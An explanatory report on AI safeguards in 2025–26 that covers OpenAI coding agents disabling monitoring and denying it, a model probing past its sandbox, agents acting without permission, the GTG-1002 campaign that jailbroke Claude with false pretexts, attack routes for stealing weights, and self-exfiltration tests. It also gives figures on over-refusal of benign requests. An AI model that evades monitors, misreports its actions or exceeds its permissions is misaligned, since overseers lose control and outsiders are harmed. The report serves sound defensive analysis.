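Outside checks are also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI's wider search of its records had led it to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

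### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not among the models whose training it had paused. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

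OpenAI intends to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. Keeping the model for research while refusing to release it fits the approach in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when the model's alignment is less certain. Once customers use the model, it needs access to their files and accounts, and its own conduct matters more. In a laboratory, a sandbox can keep a model that exceeds its scope from reaching outsiders, but a customer's agent may already have permission to take the harmful action.

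The decision is some evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release. It doesn't show how well those tests find problems, because the models in the next incidents had passed OpenAI's checks.

### Reports from October and November

On 20 October OpenAI reported that two agents doing ordinary coding work had weakened its internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates the first case to 3 October, when a GPT-6.1 Sol agent treated an instruction not to send Slack messages as a reason to suppress security alerts. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor while copying existing code and then denied doing so.

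Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that in the first case the monitor kept recording problems, but no one received the alerts. OpenAI gave neither incident its highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team. No automatic system stopped either run.

Monitoring failed here because the agents could change the software and settings it depended on. OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent launched new work with monitoring switched off, so the monitor still covered the first agent but not the new work. Monitoring is a conduct safeguard, but it needs a boundary that keeps the monitored model from altering the monitor.

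Another conduct safeguard, Auto-Review, apparently failed. OpenAI already required this automatic check on an agent's riskier actions for all internal use of its coding agent, and expected it to block attempts to get round security measures. OpenAI has now given Auto-Review specific instructions to protect monitoring. These should help, but the reviewing model still has to detect a harmful change among routine ones.

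Astra's part in this is more troubling because it did well in earlier evaluations. In one before its release, Astra never tried to bypass Auto-Review after a refusal. In another evaluation, OpenAI gave models very hard ExploitGym tasks and placed decoy targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to access the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The limits were fairly clear in both evaluations. In October, the agents were interpreting ambiguous instructions, and they decided that routine coding requests allowed them to weaken the monitoring.

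OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation for why its agents disabled their safety monitoring. The agents may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may tend to avoid it and look for excuses to do so. OpenAI plans to compare matched test cases, rerun the agents from the same point and examine the models' internal activity. Clearer instructions might correct a misunderstanding but would do less about a tendency to avoid oversight. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that both models were already available to the public.

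In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) described an internal research model that tried to reach the internet after its sandbox's proxy failed, using network software it had written. Such an attempt is misbehavior even if the sandbox blocks it.

It also resembles earlier cases in which a tool or source had stopped being useful. In May an agent couldn't open files it needed, and in September a search tool gave no helpful results. Giving agents working tools and a proper way to abandon a task when those tools fail might therefore prevent some attempts, as Anthropic's replays also suggested.

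### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because new and unpredictable behaviour can emerge each time models become more capable.

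The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the proposed contents under three headings:

- **Alignment:** Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which the run must stop. The software that grades a model shouldn't see its reasoning, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its aims.
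- **Containment:** Developers should use versions of the model taken from the training run itself to attack the sandbox and every service it could reach, including any web cache. They would first have to establish that doing so is safe.
- **Monitoring:** A live system should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically before harm occurs. Developers should keep records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can edit afterwards.

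Several of these proposals address failures OpenAI had just experienced. A working automatic pause would have shortened the September breach, and testing every reachable service might have exposed the faulty name look-up beforehand. But automatic pauses need accurate monitors, because a monitor tuned to miss almost nothing will usually raise more false alarms, and each could interrupt an expensive run.

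The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not have applied to the coding agents that weakened their monitoring in October. OpenAI has since said it will require a separate monitoring safety case for every category of internal workload and automatically end any work that does not meet this requirement. By 18 November, it was describing safety cases as part of its process. Its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

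OpenAI would still write the case for its own training run, and a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to accept weak evidence. Around 1 December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared industry standards that would require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models approached a set capability threshold. OpenAI has found that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable, and it wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether developers can still monitor them. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the standards or what role governments would have.

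## Misuse by customers: the 2025 espionage campaign and limits on Astra's cyber functions

Most of the agents described so far went beyond what anyone had asked of them. When a customer is malicious, however, the agent may be doing exactly what its user wants. The customer also controls the environment in which the agent acts. A coding agent such as Claude Code acts through the customer's own computer and internet connection, so a malicious customer can switch off any sandbox the developer supplies.

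### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

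The attackers built a program that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Claude searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. The commands ran on machines the attackers had set up, and most of the tools were freely available security software.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, according to a shorter Anthropic post with the same title. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and developing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. Those times would put the human share at only 3–4%, so Anthropic presumably counted something other than hours. It inferred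 the split from the pace and volume of requests and doesn't give a formula. The percentage is also a poor measure of how much the people mattered, since they built the system and decided when to break in and what to steal.

Human approval protects outsiders only if the approver cares about them. The attackers had a person approve each step, but that person wanted the attack to succeed.

Claude overstated its findings and sometimes reported having passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

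### Which safeguards gave way

Boundary safeguards were never likely to help, because Anthropic couldn't impose an allowlist on a network it didn't run.

Refusal training was the first safeguard to fail, because the attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing clients' defences. They also gave each copy of Claude so little context that its job looked harmless. As in Anthropic's phishing test, the harmful instructions came from the user, so checking for conflicts with the user's wishes would have found none.

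Monitoring detected the campaign, but late. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but doesn't say how long the campaign had been running. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing ways to detect automated attacks earlier.

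The bans worked because the weights had stayed on Anthropic's servers. The attackers controlled everything else, but they needed those servers to answer each request. A developer cannot cut off access this way once people can download a model.

### Doubts about the account

Nearly all the public evidence for this campaign comes from Anthropic. Its report names no victims and doesn't explain how it identified the attackers. It also lacks indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses that other organisations could use to look for the same group. AI CERTs, a certification company, notes that some researchers have urged caution because there has been little independent validation. MITRE's widely used catalogue of hacking methods has an entry on the campaign, but it draws mainly on Anthropic's account. MITRE describes the group as "likely China nexus", which is more cautious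 than Anthropic's high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

Anthropic also corrected its shorter post a day after publishing it. The original said that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The corrected version says it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic treats this pace as proof that the model was working autonomously. Several requests per second is too fast for a person typing, but an ordinary script could send prompts that quickly, so the pace is evidence of automation but not of how many decisions Claude made.

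Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence and recommends in its report that security teams use more of it. But it also admits in the report that its product helped spies, which is bad publicity for the company. The basic story is probably right, though the 80–90% figure is less certain.

Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives outsiders more to check, including indicators of compromise. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI agents to revise its malware whenever security products began to detect it. Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods in July. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic's claims couldn't be verified, but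 that criticism applies less well to this report than to the first.

Anthropic concludes that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals. This makes the 2025 account more plausible but doesn't confirm its details. Anthropic also reports banning 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That figure doesn't measure how well Anthropic detects misuse, because nobody knows how many attackers it missed.

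### The safeguards around Astra

OpenAI had to plan for the same kind of customer when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a user can build an attack from steps that are each allowed and spread them across several sessions and accounts. OpenAI therefore tries to assess whole operations as well as single requests.

It trained Astra to refuse prohibited cyber requests, including prompts written to get round its training (jailbreaks). It also trained a stricter refusal mode, which it can turn on for accounts it considers high-risk. In this mode, Astra refuses most dual-use requests, which could serve either attack or defence.

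Another safeguard is a set of classifiers, some of which examine Astra's internal activity while it writes an answer. If the activity suggests that the answer will be harmful, the system pauses the text and runs a separate check to determine whether to block it. Other classifiers quickly pick out conversations about hacking or dangerous biology and pass them to a slower model, which compares the answer with OpenAI's rules. For ordinary customers, these systems are meant to block large-scale automated searches for security flaws, and attacks that chain several flaws together.

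An OpenAI monitor also checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, and can pause or end a task. The monitor works alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so harm may occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges. In some products the user can review what happened and decide whether to resume. That is reasonable when the agent has acted against the user's wishes, but a malicious user could approve the action, so stopping such a user depends on the misuse classifiers.

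OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the monitor covers all of Astra's tool use for customers. However, the system card says that some requests from customers' own software have no identifier linking one to the next, so the monitor can raise an alert about a single request but can't reconstruct the full sequence or pause it automatically.

OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly reach its risk thresholds. Companies that build services on Astra can label requests by end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole service.

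### Vetting as a limit on who may use a capability

OpenAI initially reserved Astra's advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. It planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for approved security workers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company checks applicants' identities, requires them to attest to how they will use the model and monitors their work. Individual members have had to use hardware security keys since 1 September.

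Like a boundary, vetting applies before anyone makes a request and doesn't depend on the request's wording. But it limits who can use a capability rather than what the agent can reach. Once OpenAI approves a customer, the agent runs wherever that customer chooses, so preventing misuse depends on the customer's honesty and the remaining conduct safeguards.

Vetting also works only as well as the mechanism that keeps unvetted customers out. Ordinary customers and Daybreak Blue members can both use Astra, with different safeguards, so an ordinary customer who gets past the refusals and classifiers may obtain some of the restricted help. Restricting access to a separate model, as OpenAI does with its specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, is closer to a true boundary because customers can't use that model at all without a higher tier, Daybreak Red.

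The layers had different effects in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit, a small demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw, the model completed 5% by default and 90% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI says that Daybreak Blue removes the system-level checks, so those checks probably blocked most of these requests by default. On more advanced requests, such as bypassing a login, the rate rose only from 1.5% to 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95% of these advanced requests.

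Anthropic has also used vetting. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes classifiers and access limited to selected partners. Anthropic later reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models. This is encouraging, but attackers had less opportunity to use a restricted model, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

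A vetted customer can also lose control of an account. Anthropic describes criminals who stole keys that let software use a victim's AI account, then used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the account holder's identity wouldn't have exposed them, because the account belonged to a legitimate customer. Hardware keys make it harder to steal a login, but they don't protect a software key stored carelessly.

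### How often the safeguards are wrong

A safeguard against misuse can miss a harmful request or block a legitimate one. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured both errors using a set of requests called BioTIER. It tested Astra with safeguards in place and counted a request as refused if the system blocked it or if a panel of models judged that the answer gave no real help. OpenAI separately tested Astra's own refusals, without the production classifiers.

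| What the tester measured | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful biology requests that safeguards missed | SecureBio | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| Benign biology requests that safeguards refused | SecureBio | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| Cyber jailbreaks that the model failed to refuse | OpenAI | 41.0% | 8.5% |
| Safety score on severe biology requests (1 is best) | OpenAI | 0.943 | 0.998 |
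| Score for not refusing benign biology requests (1 is best) | OpenAI | 0.989 | 0.978 |

In SecureBio's test, Astra's safeguards refused 167 more of every 1,000 harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, and 37 more of every 1,000 benign ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of 10,000 biology requests are harmful. At Astra's rates, the safeguards would refuse 83 harmful requests and miss 17. They would also refuse about 465 legitimate requests, which would make up about 85% of all refusals.

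OpenAI's biology scores are much better than SecureBio's, even though OpenAI tested the model without its classifiers. The two tests used different requests, and SecureBio may have expected the model to refuse some that OpenAI's rules allow. A published accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which requests were tested and which ones the model was expected to refuse.

The cyber comparison is also somewhat unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI instructed automated attackers to write a fixed set of prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in Astra's training, to test whether that training carried over to new attacks. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's refusal rate was 88.4% to 94.4%.

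Missing 8.5% of jailbreaks seems a lot when attackers can try again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, so it would take far more effort if each exchange needed a new jailbreak. If an attacker needs ten prohibited answers and each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of success, getting all ten without a refusal would be almost impossible, but with retries it would take only about 118 attempts on average. The safeguard then depends heavily on somebody noticing the 108 or so refusals and closing the account.

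A universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, would remove most of that protection. OpenAI searched for jailbreaks itself and found new ones that made Astra help develop attacks, which it says it has addressed. Four outside companies tested Astra with its safeguards on and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. These testers had more information than an ordinary attacker, including which layer had blocked them. But they were looking for ways to obtain prohibited help, while GTG-1002 relied largely on requests that looked permissible. Searching for jailbreaks may therefore reveal little about how well Astra's safeguards would detect an attack made of such requests.

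### Judging intent from text

An attack and a security test can involve the same commands. Attackers need working exploits to break in, and defenders may need them to find out whether a flaw needs an urgent fix. The difference is whether the system's owner has given permission, which a model usually can't verify from a conversation. A classifier that accepts every claim of permission would let GTG-1002 through, while one that ignores such claims would block honest testers. Hugging Face was blocked in this way when commercial models refused to help it analyse the July attack.

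Astra's default settings favour blocking. In OpenAI's tests on defensive work, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks requiring a proof-of-concept exploit by default and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For cyber red-teaming, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Many of the default failures result from deliberate policy rather than classifier mistakes. For this kind of work, OpenAI has largely stopped inferring intent from the request and relies on knowing who the customer is.

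This arrangement disadvantages defenders outside the programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI expects the limits to prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix weaknesses. OpenAI also warned that false alarms could interrupt long tasks or tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Strict safeguards are still reasonable for a model with Astra's abilities. One successful attack on a widely used system could affect millions of people, while approved defenders can get wider access and blocked users may be able to do the work with a weaker model. The case for strict safeguards is strongest while attackers have no equally capable alternative. If attackers obtain one, refusing to help small companies and volunteer programmers would leave them exposed without preventing many attacks.

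### When the code runs on the provider's servers

A boundary does help against misuse if the agent's code runs on the developer's servers. In a hosted sandbox such as the one behind claude.ai, the developer controls the network and the customer can't switch the limits off. A rule restricting outbound traffic could stop an agent from scanning someone else's network even if a false story had fooled the model and every classifier. The developer would also have records of the commands that ran, as well as the customer's conversation with the model.

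GTG-1002 could have avoided such a sandbox by copying the code Claude wrote to its own machines and running it there. It would then have had to move results back and forth, by hand or with another program. That might have slowed the campaign, but the sandbox wouldn't have prevented Claude from giving harmful advice or writing attack code.

A developer could go further and offer its most dangerous cyber functions only inside a hosted sandbox, with network access limited to systems the customer has proved it may test. This would enforce limits that otherwise depend on the customer's promise. But it would be awkward for defenders, who often need to work on private networks and may not want to upload confidential code. OpenAI currently leaves its Daybreak customers to set these limits themselves. It advises them to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the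 open internet, and to test those environments regularly.

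## Protecting model weights from theft

Anthropic was able to shut out the GTG-1002 hackers because Claude's weights had stayed on its servers. If they had stolen a copy, they could have run the model on their own machines, where Anthropic's account bans, classifiers and monitoring would not have applied.

A thief also gets a model that was very expensive to train for little more than the cost of running it. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $7 for a million words. The thief still needs suitable processors and has to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

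For the most dangerous uses, unlimited time with a model may matter as much as its lack of refusals. Anthropic worries that theft would give someone persistent access for the long exchanges that developing a weapon might require. A developer can't recall a stolen copy, and the thief can pass it on. Citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, RAND counts at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Once a developer deliberately publishes a model's weights, guarding its own copies serves no purpose.

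### RAND's list of attack routes

RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, introduced the scale that AI companies and policymakers now commonly use to discuss weight security. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists. The study listed 38 ways to reach the weights, grouped into nine categories, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems.

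Four of the nine attack categories cover ordinary hacking. An attacker may run malicious code inside the company, take over an employee's login, defeat the access controls, or bypass them, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights. The other five cover suppliers; eavesdropping and attacks on air-gapped networks; physical access; people; and weaknesses specific to AI. Physical attacks range from planting a device to a military takeover. Attacks through people include bribery, extortion and getting an accomplice hired.

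Distillation, one of the AI-specific routes to theft, doesn't require access to the weights. An attacker puts many questions to a model and trains another model on the answers, producing an imitation that may be less capable than the original. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent this. The defences are closer to those against misuse, such as limiting how many requests one customer can make and watching for suspicious patterns.

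The experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation using each route was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. They considered eight routes infeasible for ordinary criminals and insiders but feasible for leading state-backed groups. They agreed much less about the abilities of the strongest attackers than about those of weaker ones. RAND warns that its scores may understate the threat, because many of the most advanced attacks never become public.

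### The five security levels

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Every level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers a system should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Basic encryption, access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers; monitoring of every copy |
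| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access; software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; limits on output speed built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Out of reach for a company acting alone in 2024 |

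SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL3 covers both insiders and criminal groups, because defending against either takes a similar investment. SL4 covers operations that the attackers can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 covers the rare cases in which a leading state makes one target a top priority and assigns a dedicated team to it. RAND concluded that protecting against such an attack would require help from the national security community.

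RAND describes the measures for each level as an estimate of the minimum, which companies should adapt to their own circumstances. It says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that says it meets SL3 is therefore judging its own defences, and another company might judge the same defences differently.

### Developments since 2024

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the techniques and know-how for improving AI systems. It lists 44 attack routes and proposes five security levels to match the original ones. These insights are harder to protect than weights, because an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation. RAND thinks most frontier developers may already have the measures required at the lower levels.

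Attackers have probably changed more than the framework has, because models such as Claude and Astra can now do much of an attacker's work. The 2024 feasibility scores predate this. A criminal group with a model like Astra might manage operations that RAND's experts expected only from state-backed groups. If so, a company that has kept its 2024 defences stops fewer attackers than its security level suggests. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, so it isn't clear which side gains more.

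### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before determining whether the model's knowledge of biological and other weapons required it. The standard includes more than 100 security controls to protect model weights, as well as safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic divided the theft of model weights into stages, each with its own controls. Attackers first get in, perhaps through an employee's laptop, a supplier, an office or a cloud service. They then extend their access until they can reach the weights, and finally send the weights out.

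At the first stage, Anthropic allows only approved software to run on employees' devices. According to Anthropic, this and its detection software block less sophisticated malware. An attacker may still be able to misuse an approved program, as with a list of approved domains.

Under two-person authorisation, an employee who requests the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires after a limited time. An intruder can't get the weights by taking over just one account. Approval fatigue could weaken this control, as it weakened the permission prompts in Claude Code. But requests for the weights should be much rarer than those prompts, and a colleague can ask why someone needs access.

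Anthropic also requires extra review of some changes to the code that protects the weights. Claude helps review routine changes, particularly in less sensitive files, which saves engineers time. There is good reason for people to check the more sensitive changes themselves, because OpenAI's coding agents weakened OpenAI's own monitoring in October 2026.

Other controls are meant to detect intruders who have already got in. In plans published in 2024, Anthropic proposed planting fake model weights. Employees would have no reason to open them, so any attempt to do so would be a strong sign of an intrusion. The ASL-3 report confirms that Anthropic uses decoys but doesn't say whether they include fake weights.

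### Attackers outside the ASL-3 standard

ASL-3 covers outside attackers similar to those in RAND's SL3, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, and state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic justifies this by saying that further tests should confirm that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. That may be true of weapons, but a state might also want the weights for their commercial value or to speed up its own AI research.

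ASL-3 is weaker than SL3 against insiders. On 14 May 2025, about a week before activating the standard, Anthropic narrowed its scope to exclude all "sophisticated insiders". Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A sophisticated insider is an employee who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore doesn't promise strong protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights. Two-person authorisation still makes theft harder for these employees, unless the second person is an accomplice or approves requests without checking them.

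### How long it would take to send the weights

Anthropic's most unusual ASL-3 measure is a limit on how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights. Because the weight files are very large, the limit slows even an intruder who has defeated all the earlier controls, which allows more time to detect the theft.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 2 terabytes of weights. Sending them takes about 2.3 days at 10 megabytes per second and about 231 days at 100 kilobytes per second. These speeds are only examples, since Anthropic doesn't publish its limits.

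| Storage per parameter | Total size | At 10 MB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 100 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes | 2 TB | 2.3 days | 23 days | 231 days |
| One byte | 1 TB | 1.2 days | 12 days | 116 days |
| Half a byte | 0.5 TB | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |

Storing parameters less precisely could shorten a theft, as the lower rows show. Developers often do this to make a model cheaper to run, and a thief might accept some loss of quality in return for a smaller file. A model with fewer parameters would also take less time to send.

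The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes out. If ten routes each allowed 100 kilobytes per second, an intruder who used them all could send the 2-terabyte file in 23 days. Someone who carried the weights out on a storage device would avoid the limit. Developers also have legitimate reasons to move whole models, for example to a new data centre, and a thief could exploit an exception made for such a transfer. An intruder who took over the software that enforces the limit might also raise it. RAND's SL4 includes limits built into the hardware, which should be much harder to change remotely.

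Slowing a transfer protects the weights only if somebody notices and stops it. In July 2026 OpenAI's investigation began 11 days after agents had reached the internet. An intruder sending 100 kilobytes per second for 11 days would have moved 95 gigabytes, about 5% of the 2-terabyte file. At 10 megabytes per second, the intruder would have finished copying the whole file on the third day.

Setting a very low limit is difficult because a company has to send other data too. At roughly six bytes per word, 100 kilobytes per second is enough for almost 17,000 words of answers per second. A popular service may need far more than that, and staff also have to transfer code and logs. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped to reduce them until a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected. Introducing the limits had already forced the company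 to work out how data left its systems, which helped it detect intrusions. It said it might eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks.

### What Anthropic's 2026 policy promises

Anthropic explains that under its earlier policies, it was supposed to introduce stricter safeguards, including against weight theft, if a model exceeded a certain capability level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two differ considerably on weight security.

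| What the models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Take precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
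| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Do ambitious security research; log all critical development work and have AI check the logs | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive |

Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, for the same competitive reasons that led it to withdraw its pledge to pause training. It has promised to try to follow them if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Its only unconditional promise about the strength of its weight security is therefore to keep it at least as good as ASL-3, even if the theft of its models becomes much more dangerous.

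Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out more ambitious goals. By April 2026, Anthropic had started two "moonshot" research projects as part of an effort to find ways to protect its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers. This research may improve security later, but starting it doesn't make the weights safer now. The roadmap's goals aren't binding, although Anthropic says it will publicly grade its progress. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company accepts that missing a goal would "reflect poorly" on it.

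thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the February version of the policy, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. This criticism is most persuasive for the higher capability levels. At the lowest level Anthropic has promised to keep particular protections, and an outside reviewer with enough access could check whether it has done so.

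### OpenAI's lock-down in July 2026

OpenAI had to secure a set of weights quickly after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says that by 23 July it had shut down all known work using the research prototype's family of models and locked down their weights. On 29 July it found and shut down another version that was still running with little traffic, so it evidently hadn't known about every place where these models were running.

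OpenAI then moved the saved versions of the models to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began re-encrypting the models under new keys. It doesn't explain why new keys were necessary. One likely reason is that agents had gained administrator control of a group of machines and obtained access tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's secrets, so the company could no longer be sure its old keys were safe.

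New keys protect a stored file from someone who has stolen an old key, but not if the thief has already decrypted a copy. Removing the scattered copies closed off a different route to the weights. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways to get past a company's main defences.

OpenAI has not reported any theft of these weights. The lock-down may have been at least as useful for controlling how its own staff used the models, since researchers could no longer start one from a forgotten copy. OpenAI has also added tools to its research network that look for stolen data and unusually large transfers. These could slow or expose a weight theft, much as Anthropic's bandwidth limits could, if someone responds to the alerts.

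### Could a model copy its own weights?

A model could in principle steal its own weights and run a copy outside the developer's control, which researchers call self-exfiltration. Autonomous replication is the ability of a model to copy itself to other servers, manage those copies and earn enough money to keep them running. METR found that only some of the company safety policies it compared covered this ability.

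An AI agent doesn't automatically have direct access to its own weights. To steal them, it would have to escape its sandbox, reach the computers that hold the weights, obtain a decrypted copy and send it out. It would then need somewhere to run the copy, which for a frontier model means several powerful processors and a way to pay for them. The controls against human thieves apply to most of these steps, and the bandwidth calculation is the same.

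RepliBench, a set of tests the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, covers the necessary skills separately: obtaining money and computing power, copying weights, setting up on new machines and continuing to run there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. Models could copy weights from systems with simple security, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

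Allowing ten attempts makes a model look more capable than it would be in a real theft. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only about 7% of the time has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. In a real theft, the model would also have to complete all the steps in sequence, and a failed attempt might alert the developer. The institute concluded that the models it tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. Later in 2025 it reported that success rates in its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%, though it still considered a real attempt unlikely to succeed.

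Those results are now old, and OpenAI's agents showed some of the same skills in the July 2026 incident. OpenAI describes one agent that downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from another user's account. The 2-terabyte weights in the example above would be about 2,700 times as large. The agents did not appear to be trying to copy themselves, so their behaviour is better evidence of what such models can do than of whether they would try to copy themselves.

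Anthropic's policy treats AI systems as possible insiders. At its highest capability threshold, Anthropic plans to search its development logs for worrying behaviour by both employees and models.

### Legal duties on weight security

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models, and the infrastructure they run on, with adequate cybersecurity. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including outsiders not backed by a state as well as insiders. The Code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems as an insider threat. Signatories must also adopt the measures listed in the Code, or others that achieve the same aims. The list includes encryption, restricted access, a record of where the weights are stored and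 independent security reviews.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law doesn't prescribe a security level, but according to the text quoted by METR, developers must also implement and comply with their own frameworks. A detailed security commitment therefore creates a stronger legal duty than a vague one, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to avoid detail.

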